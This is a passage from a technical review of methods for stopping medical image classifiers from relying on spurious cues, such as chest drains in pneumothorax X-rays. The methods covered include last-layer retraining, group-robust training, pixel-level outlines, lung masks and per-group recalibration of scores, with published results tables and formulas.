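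Disentanglement left less information about the patient's sex in the disease features. A simple classifier could read sex from these features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, where 50% is chance. On these X-rays, disentanglement brought no measurable gain in diagnosis. It may have helped on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the cue, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. However, the result with rebalancing alone varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

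### Retraining the last layer on medical images

DFR has produced a large gain on Waterbirds but not on chest X-rays, where the spurious cue is a chest drain. In 2022 Izmailov and colleagues applied it to a DenseNet-121 trained to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14. They scored the model by the lower of two AUROCs, one for pneumothoraces with drains and one for those without.

| Training | Before DFR | After DFR |
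|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| Weighted by diagnosis | 0.713 | 0.725 |

Weighting by diagnosis protected the worst group about as well as DFR and needed no drain labels. Group DRO could not be used because the training images lacked them.

The team's version of DFR also differed greatly from the original. Only the pneumothorax images had drain labels, so there was no group of drains without pneumothorax to balance. The team trained the new last layer on all the validation images without balancing them: 10,714 without pneumothorax, 204 with an untreated pneumothorax and 300 with a drain. Drains were still associated with the disease in that set, and nothing discouraged the classifier from using them. Izmailov and colleagues accepted this, reasoning that a classifier may use drains without harming any other group if no patient without pneumothorax has one. But the Munich data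 show that such patients exist, although the labels in the team's dataset don't identify them.

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender tested DFR and Group DRO under much harsher conditions. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in the smallest group. Their medical data were microscope images rather than X-rays. The task in Camelyon17 is to recognise breast cancer metastases, and the cue is the colour of the slide, which reveals the hospital. The other collection shows ovarian follicles, which must be classified as resting or growing, with their size as the cue.

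Three other tested methods use explanations of the network's behaviour. P-ClArC finds the direction in feature space that represents the cue and removes it, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network's prediction changes, asks a teacher whether the diagnosis has really changed, and retrains the network on the edits that wrongly changed its prediction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first Camelyon17 set had two rare groups and the second had one.

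| Method | Camelyon17, two rare groups | Camelyon17, one rare group | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 9.2 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| DFR | 23.0 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 53.9 | 75.6 | 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 62.6 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| CFKD | 45.9 | 36.2 | 66.7 |

A different method performed best each time. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective across all nine of their datasets, most of which consisted of artificial images or faces. But CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. In practice, a human expert could be the teacher instead, but would have to look through the edited images.

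DFR had its own disadvantage because Delzer and Bender gave all methods the same data, so the last layer was retrained on images the network had already seen in training. For Camelyon17, there were eight such images per group. The network usually classified these images perfectly already, leaving almost no error to correct. DFR worked well on the follicle set, which had 93 images per group, of which the network classified 81.6% correctly. Anyone planning to use DFR should set the balanced images aside before training begins.

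### When every pneumothorax has a drain

All the methods that weight or balance groups need at least some misaligned images. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to manage without them in an experiment on CheXpert. Their training set had 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. A linear classifier with weights *w* made the diagnosis from the output of RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder for X-rays. If *v* is the direction in the encoder's features that separates images with and without drains, the simplest form of their method adds a penalty to the ordinary error:

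$$L = L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2 .$$

With a large λ, the classifier can hardly use that direction, even though drains predict the diagnosis perfectly in training.

Usually somebody has to label drains to find *v*. Fel and colleagues instead had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, choose the features. They first broke the encoder's output down into 12,288 more specific features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax. The model described what each feature responded to and rated how spurious it was. It picked out drains, heart monitor wires, text on the image and black borders. The researchers then compared images in which the chosen features were strong with images in which they were weak to find *v* and several further directions to penalise.

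Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same classifier learned from balanced groups. Several versions of the new method matched or exceeded balanced training. But with only 25 test patients in each group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the experiment can't show that any version is better than balanced training.

The method also relied on drain labels, although the language model was never given them. Drain labels were needed to select the 600 X-rays used to work out the directions, because each diagnosis had equal numbers with and without drains. The team also used drain labels on the validation set to choose every setting, including the number of directions.

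### Waterbirds as a guide to medical images

Researchers often choose a method because it did well on Waterbirds. In Nadir and colleagues' comparison, SpurCon did best on Waterbirds and both medical datasets, but the ranking of the other methods changed. JTT beat reweighting by 5 points on Waterbirds but lost to it by 14 on CheXpert and 8 on ISIC. The networks may explain some or all of this reversal, since reweighting had the benefit of medical pretraining only on the medical datasets.

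Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on the everyday photographs of ImageNet and fitted a new last layer on balanced validation images from Waterbirds. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer, this rose only to 92.9%. The larger version of ImageNet also includes many of the same kinds of bird. A method can therefore do well on Waterbirds just by making better use of features the network already has.

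Every network that Izmailov and colleagues tried on ChestX-ray14 improved when it trained on the X-rays themselves. The network has to learn the faint edge of a collapsed lung from images in which a chest drain often reveals the diagnosis. The team also compared 40 networks on ChestX-ray14 and 78 on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy after DFR, but this relationship did not hold on the X-rays.

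SubpopBench, the 2023 benchmark from Yang and colleagues, includes both medical images and Waterbirds, but it can't settle whether these methods work when the cue is a chest drain. Its MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert tasks are to predict whether an X-ray shows any disease at all. CXRMultisite does contain a spurious cue, the hospital, but pneumonia is so rare in the benchmark's version that low worst-group scores may have little to do with that cue.

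Current evidence gives no reason to expect methods to rank the same on medical images as on Waterbirds. Reweighting on a frozen medical encoder is a stronger starting point than its middling rank on Waterbirds suggests, and more elaborate methods should have to beat it on the same encoder.

### Group labels for choosing a model

Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Most of Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds depended on when training stopped, as it scored 68.5% at the end of training and 90.7% at the best stopping point. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which worst-group accuracy fell by over 20% when researchers chose models by average validation accuracy. In their own tests, they avoided most of the loss by choosing models by accuracy on whichever of the two diagnoses the model classified less accurately.

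Group labels are not enough if the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender's smallest validation groups had two images, so a model could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. If one model is right on 70% of such cases and another on 50%, and their errors are independent, the better model would score higher on two images only 47% of the time. It would tie 36% of the time and score lower 17% of the time.

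Mistaken group labels can make worst-group accuracy lower than it would be with no correction. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true groups with groups inferred from heat maps, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the Camelyon17 set with one rare group fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. SpurCon lost less accuracy with moderate errors. Its worst-group accuracy on ISIC fell from 65.0% to 60.8% when Nadir and colleagues corrupted 10% of the predicted ruler labels. With 20% corrupted, it fell to 54.7%, less than reweighting achieved with the uncorrupted predictions.

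Müller and Berens kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error, without using worst-group scores to decide when to stop. Rebalancing still raised the AUROC on the reversed test set from 0.46 to 0.84. But they knew the sex of every patient in the training set because CheXpert records it, whereas neither CheXpert nor ChestX-ray14 came with a label for chest drains.

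## Training with the location of disease and finer labels

Group-robust methods need labels for the cue, either given or inferred by a program, which is a problem when nobody has noticed the cue. Doctors can instead mark where the disease is. An ordinary label records only that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to predict it from the chest drain instead of the lung's edge. If doctors outline the trapped air, the network can be trained to classify each pixel. Most of the drain lies outside the outline, and marking those parts as pneumothorax counts as an error at every pixel.

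*Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) compares labels for the whole image with boxes around the disease and with exact outlines. Labels can also be made finer by distinguishing more findings. The paper cites a commercial model trained on 127 findings, five of which are types of chest drain.

### Cue and disease, pixel by pixel

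Saab and colleagues first worked through the idea in a simple model. An image has *n* × *n* pixels, a disease label *y* and a cue label *s*. Each pixel can belong to the disease (*Y*<sub>ij</sub> = 1) or to the cue (*S*<sub>ij</sub> = 1). The training label *Ỹ*<sub>ij</sub> is less exact, because it is 1 for every pixel within about *n*/*r* pixels of a diseased one, horizontally and vertically. With *r* = 1 the label covers the whole image, and with *r* = *n* it outlines the disease exactly.

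The theory concerns two quantities, where *X*<sub>ij</sub> is the brightness of a pixel:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}\big(X_{ij} \mid \tilde{Y}_{ij}=1\big), \qquad M = I\big(S_{ij};\, Y_{ij} \mid \tilde{Y}_{ij}=1\big).$$

*V* is the variance of the positively labelled pixels. A loose label puts air, healthy lung, ribs and drain into one class, so *V* is high. *M* is the mutual information between cue and disease among those pixels, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel belongs to the cue helps in guessing whether it belongs to the disease. A perfect outline labels only diseased pixels as positive, so there is nothing left to guess and *M* is zero.

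The paper's artificial images show how the two quantities behave. They have 40 × 40 pixels, with a faint 8 × 8 square as the disease and a conspicuous 12 × 12 square as the cue. Let γ be the share of positively labelled pixels that are really diseased, and *w* the share of healthy pixels that belong to the cue. If the average brightness is μ<sub>a</sub> in the disease, μ<sub>s</sub> in the cue and 0 elsewhere, with noise of variance σ², then

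$$V = \sigma^2 + \gamma\mu_a^2 + w(1-\gamma)\mu_s^2 - \big[\gamma\mu_a + w(1-\gamma)\mu_s\big]^2 .$$

With the paper's values (μ<sub>a</sub> = 2, μ<sub>s</sub> = −10, σ = 1), *V* is 1 for a perfect outline and 9.5 for a label that covers the whole image. It is still 6.0 for a square label only one pixel too wide on each side.

The mutual information rises before it falls. It is about 0.006 bits for the whole-image label, rises to 0.051 bits for the label that is one pixel too wide, and then drops to zero. Saab and colleagues prove a decline only for labels so tight that at least 64% of the marked pixels are diseased. They mention that a "slight increase" may come first, but in their own example it is about ninefold. *M* also seems to be the wrong quantity to use. Positively labelled pixels all come from diseased images, so the only link between cue and disease that *M* can measure is that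 the two never share a pixel. It leaves out the correlation between cue and disease across patients, which is the worrying one.

The experiment on these images supports the idea better than the second theorem does. As the labels became more precise, the network did better on misaligned cases. Its internal features for healthy images with and without the cue also became more alike, with their average cosine similarity rising from 0.13 to 0.89.

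### Drains that run into the disease

The model assumes that cue and disease never overlap:

$$\Pr(S_{ij}=1 \mid Y_{ij}=1) = 0 .$$

Saab and colleagues call this assumption a simplification, and it does not hold for chest drains. The tip of a drain can lie in the pocket of air and so inside the outline, where its pixels count as pneumothorax. The rest of the tube leads to the air, so a network trained to detect pneumothorax can use the drain to locate the air, however exact the outline is.

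Ink should fit the assumption better, since doctors usually draw beside or around a lesion. But a box's corners extend past the lesion, so a box may include ink that an outline would exclude. The paper gives no overlap figure for ink, but it does for other artefacts in skin images. Hair always overlapped the lesion, gel bubbles did so in about half of the images that had them, rulers in about a fifth, and dark corners rarely. Even after training with outlines, the gap in the network's performance between images with and without an artefact was largest for the artefacts that overlap the lesion most and smallest for dark corners. The theory predicts this, and it also implies that outlines will do little about a scanner's noise pattern, which covers the whole image, including the disease.

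### Image labels, boxes and outlines compared

For pneumothorax, Saab and colleagues used the radiologist's outlines in the SIIM-ACR dataset. They kept 1,000 of its X-rays for testing and calculated the AUROC on all of them and on the misaligned cases alone. For melanoma, they used 2,594 ISIC images and the trap split from Bissoto and colleagues, in which the correlations between the diagnosis and seven artefacts are reversed in the test set. GEORGE, one of the methods in the table, clusters the features of a first network and runs Group DRO on the clusters.

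| Training | X-rays, all test cases | X-rays, misaligned cases | Skin lesions, correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels, ordinary training | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Image labels, JTT | 0.926 | 0.559 | 0.444 |
| Image labels, GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 | 0.514 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

The methods differ little in the first column. But on misaligned X-rays, the network did slightly worse than guessing when trained with image labels and scored 0.82 when trained with outlines.

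Part of that gain may come from the network rather than the labels. The team trained a ResNet-50 on image labels, but for boxes and outlines they used a U-Net, a network designed to label pixels, with a newer encoder. They also varied the U-Net's training images by distorting them and changing their brightness. The network and procedure were the same for boxes and outlines, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.82 on X-rays fairly measures the benefit of outlines' greater precision. On skin images, the U-Net trained with boxes did no better than the ResNet-50, which also suggests that the network does not explain the whole gain.

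It is less clear why boxes failed on skin images. Saab and colleagues found that the boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines did, and suspect that they included too many artefacts. Their variance figures are consistent with this, as boxes roughly halved the variance of positively labelled pixels on X-rays (from 0.99 to 0.47) but only reduced it from 1.28 to 1.14 on skin images.

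In the comparison with group-robust training, JTT and GEORGE both have to guess the groups, and the table includes no method that trains with real drain labels, such as reweighting by group. It therefore can't show whether a hospital would do better to pay for outlines of the disease or for labels of the drains. Training with drain labels can work without any outlines. Zhao and colleagues used predicted drain labels and raised the AUROC for patients without drains in all five of their test cohorts, from 0.701 to 0.898 in the Nagoya cohort. Their network's heat maps also located the pneumothorax better than those of several medical foundation models.

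### The price of an outline

Once a doctor has found the disease, a yes-or-no label takes one click and a box takes two. Saab and colleagues assume 45 clicks for an outline, one second per click and a wage of $100 an hour. For 10,000 diseased images, boxes then cost $280 more than plain labels, and outlines cost $12,200 more. Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of around 100 clicks per outline, which would more than double the added cost of outlines.

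Even a small number of outlines helps. Training with outlines on 600 images, about 300 of them diseased, gave an AUROC of 0.656 on misaligned X-rays. By the same arithmetic, those 300 outlines cost about $370 more than plain labels. At this size, boxes did about as well (0.654) and added only about $8. Outlines did better than boxes only with more data, with an AUROC of 0.749 compared with 0.715 at 2,200 images.

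The team also tried two ways to get more out of few outlines. The semi-supervised method adds X-rays without outlines. A first network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image, then draws outlines on the X-rays that lack them. A second network trains on both the drawn and the real outlines. In the contrastive version, the first network learns to produce similar features for diseased pixels instead of for altered copies.

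| Training images with labels | Outlines only | Semi-supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.697 |
| 1,100 | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.704 |
| 2,200 | 0.749 | 0.741 | 0.738 |

The abstract claims a gain of 5 points with very few samples, but the published gains at 600 images are 2.3 and 4.1 points. The plain method's scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across training runs, and at 2,200 images it scored slightly higher than both refinements. The case for outlines doesn't depend on these refinements.

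### Outlines and the Munich X-rays

Rueckel and colleagues had tested outlines a year earlier, in their 2021 study from Munich. They annotated only the pneumothorax for training, tracing the separated lung edge and the chest wall to form a polygon. They recorded drains only to divide up the test images. They argued that annotating a cue requires knowing about it, whereas outlining the disease might also protect against cues nobody has found.

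The test set had images from 677 patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 170 of them without a drain, and 2,302 images with no pneumothorax, 293 of them with a drain. The team compared two prototypes. The first is the network with the 0.17 gap between pneumothoraces with and without drains, and nearly half of its positive images already had outlines.

| | First prototype | Second prototype |
|---|---|---|
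| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Pneumothorax images | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of these with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, all one-sided cases | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, cases with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC, cases without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank to 0.06, and the improvement was largest for the untreated patients. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, a drain no longer made a statistically significant difference, although only 101 of these cases had no drain. The remaining bias was mostly in the smallest pneumothoraces. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that this is because annotators could outline only pneumothoraces large enough to trace, so the network had few small ones to learn from.

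It is hard to say how much of this was due to the outlines. The second prototype also trained on images from several other clinics, and its labels were cleaner because its positive cases no longer included any that came only from text-mined reports. Its training images also included X-rays from the Munich hospital where the test took place. The team had set aside half of its 1,526 pneumothorax images for training, so up to 766 of the 3,993 positives, or 19%, could have come from that hospital, even though the paper treats the Munich X-rays as unimportant because they made up 3.38% of all training images. The first prototype did worse overall than the best network without any outlines, which scored 0.778, so outlines for half of the positives evidently weren't enough to make up for its other weaknesses.

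### Networks that may look only at the disease

Saab and colleagues trained networks to draw the outline. Another family of methods keeps the yes-or-no task and uses the outline to restrict which parts of the image may affect the answer. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, tested two of them on pneumothorax. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalises the network if small changes outside the outline would alter its output:

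$$L = L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\Big[(1-Y_{ij})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial X_{ij}}\sum_k \log \hat{p}_k\Big]^2 ,$$

where *p̂*<sub>k</sub> is the predicted probability of class *k*. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the outline and penalises the network if its internal features change.

The team used only 1,170 SIIM-ACR images for training and validation, and tested on four sets of 4,607 X-rays from other hospitals or older patients. The last column shows ActDiff with a wider mask.

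| Test images | Ordinary training | RRR, outlines | ActDiff, outlines | ActDiff, edges of both lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| CheXpert | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.802 |
| CheXpert, older patients | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.726 |
| NIH, older patients | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.731 |

Forcing the network to rely on the outlined area never beat ordinary training, and ActDiff lowered the score by almost 7 points on average. To find out what the outlines missed, the team studied eye-tracking recordings of experts labelling the X-rays. The experts had looked over most of the lungs apart from the centre, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer parts matter most for this diagnosis. Masks of these outer parts brought ActDiff roughly level with ordinary training. With 8,540 images for training and validation, the two methods beat ordinary training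 by an average of 1.35 points when they used these masks. Most of that gain came from the wider masks, since the methods only matched ordinary training with the original outlines.

These results do not contradict the gains on misaligned cases, because the test sets do not measure performance on those cases separately. The test images differ from the training images in hospital and age, and the team did not separate patients with and without drains. Drains are also associated with pneumothorax at Stanford and the NIH, so a network that had stopped using them could score lower there even as it became safer for untreated patients. Parmar and colleagues do show that an outline can be too tight. A radiologist compares the line at the lung's edge with the rest of the lung and with the other side, and a network probably needs some of that context too.

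Keeping only the lesion in a dermoscopy image involves a similar trade-off. It removes ink and rulers on the surrounding skin, but it also changes the image greatly, as Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*.

### Automatic masks

Much of the recent work replaces the doctor's outline with a mask drawn by a program. Most of these programs mark the lungs rather than the disease. A lung mask hides side markers and text in the corners, but a chest drain stays visible because it passes over the lung.

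*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (Miao, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general medical segmentation model to draw lung masks on 10,486 NIH images. Across five diseases, which did not include pneumothorax, a ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.794 on full images, 0.786 with tight masks and 0.792 with loose ones. By contrast, *AnyCXR* (2025) reports that automatic anatomy masks raised the AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.868 to 0.893. This overall score could rise whether or not the network still relied on chest drains.

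Masks are more revealing as a test. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on full X-rays from PadChest and then hid parts of the test images. For all five diseases, including pneumothorax, the networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. A radiology resident who tried to diagnose images without lungs found 2 of 35 findings. Some of the networks' success may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart remains visible between the lungs, and the shape of the removed area can also reveal a disease. When the team trained new networks on the lungs alone and tested them on full NIH images, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.60, compared with 0.56 after training on full images, which is still far too low to be useful. For the other four diseases, training on full images did better than training on precisely masked lungs.

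Other researchers guide a network's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to the result. *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026) reports modest gains from directing attention to the line where the lung meets the chest wall. Constraining all six of the network's attention heads lowered performance, which suggests, as with the tight outlines on X-rays, that it helps to let the network use other parts of the image.

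Training a network on outlines and diagnoses together doesn't guarantee that its diagnosis will depend on the outlined area. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, on both. They then measured how often the patch most similar to the network's summary of the image lay in a box around the disease. On SIIM-ACR, joint training raised this share from 4% to 12%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 trained without outlines reached 41% and was also more accurate. On skin images, the share fell from 39% to 27%, even though the transformer had learned to outline the lesions almost perfectly.

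## Correcting scores for the disease rate in each group

Outlines and group weights change what a network learns. In September 2026, Kina and Petersen proposed correcting a trained network's scores without changing the network, using one correction for patients who have a chest drain and another for those who don't. In their main test, this raised an ordinary network's misaligned AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73. They conclude that the network had learned the signs of pneumothorax, and that the errors came mainly from the last layers, which turn those signs into a score.

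### Why the scores go wrong

The argument begins with the claim that ordinary training tends to calibrate a classifier separately for patients with and without the cue. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a version of this. They compare a classifier's average error *L*(*f*) with the error *L*\* of the best possible classifier, which sees the image and also knows the group (here, all patients with a drain or all those without). For squared error, the average gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true rates in each group satisfies

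$$\text{gap} \le 4\sqrt{L(f) - L^*} .$$

The bound on the gap rises from 0.04 to 0.4 as the excess error rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a mediocre classifier. The excess error may also be large if the group can't be determined from the image. This is less of a concern with drains, which networks detect easily.

When a spurious cue is correlated with a disease, prevalence differs between patients with and without the cue. Kina and Petersen built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not. If the two diagnoses were equally common, the prevalence was 75% with a drain and 25% without one. If the lungs show no evidence either way, a calibrated classifier should give a patient with a drain a 75% probability of pneumothorax and a patient without one 25%, although both should get 50% on balanced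 test data.

A rough calculation suggests that correcting for each group's disease rate is enough to explain even a very bad result. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.73 within each group and the evidence it gets from the lungs follows bell curves. If it were perfectly calibrated to disease rates of 0.75 and 0.25 in the two groups, its aligned AUROC would be 0.99 and its misaligned AUROC 0.12, compared with 0.995 and 0.226 for the real DenseNet-121.

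### Moving a score to a common prevalence

If *r* is the original score, π<sub>g</sub> the prevalence in the patient's group and π\* the common prevalence, the corrected score is

$$r' = \frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\, r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\, r + \dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}\,(1-r)} .$$

If π\* = 0.5 and a patient with a drain has a score of 0.75, the numerator is 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5 and the denominator is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so the corrected score is 0.5. A score of 0.25 for a patient without a drain also becomes 0.5.

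The formula divides the odds of disease by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for patients without one. The score of a patient with a drain falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and the score of a patient without one rises from 0.40 to 0.67, so the second patient now ranks above the first.

The choice of common prevalence doesn't affect how patients are ranked, because changing it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, but it does affect their probabilities. For example, a score of 0.5 corrected to a prevalence of 50% should become 0.05 at a hospital where 5% of patients have a pneumothorax. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a carefully tuned cut-off may also stop working when the prevalence changes.

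*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same kind of correction by separating the evidence in a score, which stays fixed, from the prevalence. This works only if the prevalence changes while the images within each diagnosis stay the same, a condition that *Shift Happens* (2021) states formally. Drains may well violate it, because many of the undrained pneumothoraces in a training set were probably too small to need a drain, whereas an emergency department also sees large ones that nobody has treated yet.

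### A training penalty and a later correction

Kina and Petersen turned the argument into two methods. One adds a penalty during training:

$$L = L_{\text{disease}} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(\sigma_1 + \sigma_0\big) .$$

Here σ<sub>1</sub> is the standard deviation, across the two groups, of the average score for pneumothorax images, and σ<sub>0</sub> is the same for images without pneumothorax. For example, σ<sub>1</sub> is positive if the network gives pneumothoraces an average score of 0.9 with a drain and 0.5 without one, and zero if both averages are 0.7. Averages over a small batch of images are unreliable, so a second version of the penalty stores the scores of all training images and averages over the whole set. The penalty needs drain labels in training but not when a hospital uses the classifier.

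The other method, called post-hoc recalibration, corrects the scores after training. It fits one calibration curve to the validation images with a drain and another to those without, weighting the two diagnoses equally each time. The curves have three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*:

$$\log\frac{r'}{1-r'} = a\log r - b\log(1-r) + c .$$

With *a* = *b* = 1, this is the prevalence formula, and *c* is −log 3 with a drain and +log 3 without one. Other values of *a* and *b* also correct general over- or underconfidence, so any benefit may not come entirely from correcting for the difference in prevalence.

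### Calibration against equal average scores

The penalty pulls against calibration by group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two goals are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. To see why, let *a* now be the average score of patients with pneumothorax and *b* the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same with and without a drain. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its prevalence:

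$$0.75a + 0.25b = 0.75, \qquad 0.25a + 0.75b = 0.25 .$$

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains even if only a weighted sum of the two error rates has to match between groups. Ordinary training favours calibration, and Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show that average scores must differ more between groups as a classifier approaches the best possible one.

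Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the trade-off on income data. Among people with the same outcome, they forced a network's features to have the same distribution in both demographic groups. The gap in error rates between the groups fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but the calibration gap rose from 0.02 to 0.15.

Calibrating both groups to a common prevalence removes the conflict because it makes the two equations identical. But the scores are then no longer correct for the patients in the training data. For example, three quarters of those with a drain and a corrected score of 0.5 had a pneumothorax.

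Equal average scores can also be the wrong goal. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease is more severe in one group, matching the groups hides a real difference. Drained pneumothoraces tend to be larger, so a classifier that used only the lungs might still give them higher scores, and the penalty would discourage this. But they also prove that scores matched within each diagnosis stay matched when prevalence changes, provided the images within each diagnosis and group stay the same.

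### Results on CheXpert and SIIM-ACR

The CheXpert experiment used 2,307 images for training, 577 for validation and 100 for testing. The SIIM-ACR experiment used 8,460, 2,115 and 100 images, respectively. Kina and Petersen ran each experiment ten times.

They compared their methods with ordinary training, Just Train Twice, DFR, and CDAN and CMMD, two methods that discourage features that reveal the drain among patients with the same diagnosis. On CheXpert they also tested two frozen medical encoders, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP. For these encoders, DFR was the only mitigation method besides their own. The penalty in the table is the version that averages over the whole training set.

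| Dataset, network and training | Aligned / misaligned AUROC before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, DenseNet-121, ordinary | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| CheXpert, DenseNet-121, DFR | 0.806 / 0.452 | 0.720 / 0.590 |
| CheXpert, MedSigLIP, ordinary | 0.893 / 0.568 | 0.757 / 0.874 |
| CheXpert, MedSigLIP, penalty | 0.681 / 0.857 | 0.577 / 0.912 |
| CheXpert, MedImageInsight, ordinary | 0.898 / 0.642 | 0.730 / 0.893 |
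| CheXpert, MedImageInsight, penalty | 0.773 / 0.890 | 0.683 / 0.943 |
| SIIM-ACR, DenseNet-121, ordinary | 0.991 / 0.496 | 0.893 / 0.731 |
| SIIM-ACR, DenseNet-121, penalty | 0.873 / 0.613 | 0.861 / 0.630 |

For the CheXpert DenseNet, recalibration after ordinary training gave the best balance of the two scores, with a harmonic mean of 0.73. The two versions of the penalty did best among the methods that act during training, followed by CDAN. Aligned AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the model no longer gets the easy cases right by detecting the drain.

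The correction overshot on the frozen encoders. Scores calibrated to the same prevalence in both groups should normally give similar aligned and misaligned AUROCs, but MedImageInsight's aligned AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.730 while its misaligned AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.893. The test images may differ from the validation images, or the reversal may partly be chance. This encoder's results varied by only about 0.003 between runs, but that doesn't rule out chance, because all ten runs used the same test images, with only 25 for each combination of diagnosis and drain.

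The frozen encoders also fit the theory less well. A calculation like the earlier one predicts a misaligned AUROC of about 0.4 for MedImageInsight after ordinary training, but the measured value was 0.642. The classifier evidently relied on drains less than the training data would have justified. Its best result came from the penalty alone (a harmonic mean of 0.83), and recalibrating afterwards made the result worse, which Kina and Petersen do not explain.

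On SIIM-ACR, they report that recalibration outperformed Saab and colleagues' training with boxes around the disease, though only narrowly on misaligned cases (0.731 against 0.720). Training with exact outlines had done better than either, but the test sets differ, so these scores don't show which method is best. One practical advantage of training with outlines is that nobody needs to record drains when the classifier is in use.

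### What recalibration leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing calibration curve cannot change the order of patients' scores within a group. For example, the prevalence formula would raise the scores of three patients without drains from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 to 0.25, 0.43 and 0.67. The third score now passes a cut-off of 0.5, which could save a life, but the classifier is no better at identifying which of the three has a pneumothorax. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, the AUROC is the same before and after the correction.

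Kallus and Zhou used such curves in 2019 to even out the rankings between groups. For predictions of heart disease in women and men, one cross-group score fell from 0.795 to 0.761 and the other rose from 0.737 to 0.758, while the overall AUROC hardly changed.

In a balanced test set, the overall AUROC is the average of the aligned score, the misaligned score and the two within-group scores. For the CheXpert DenseNet, recalibration raised the sum of the aligned and misaligned scores from 1.22 to 1.46. The within-group scores stayed the same, so the overall AUROC rose by only about 0.06.

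The experiment shows that the DenseNet had learned something about lungs. If its score had depended only on the drain, it would have been constant within each group, and recalibration would have brought both AUROCs to 0.5. But we can't tell from the 0.73 how well the network recognises an untreated pneumothorax, because Kina and Petersen don't report AUROCs within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, the result would fit an AUROC of 0.73 in both groups, but also 0.84 with drains and 0.59 without them.

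It also doesn't follow that the features were good enough, because better features evidently helped. After recalibration, both frozen encoders had harmonic means above 0.80 on CheXpert, compared with 0.73 for the DenseNet. Recalibration used the drain status of every test patient, which DFR on its own did not. This weakens the comparison with DFR, which Kina and Petersen also take as a sign that retraining the last layer is unnecessary.

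There are theoretical reasons for doubt as well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a simple linear network that can predict the label from a real feature and a spurious one. At the training optimum, the real feature gets the share

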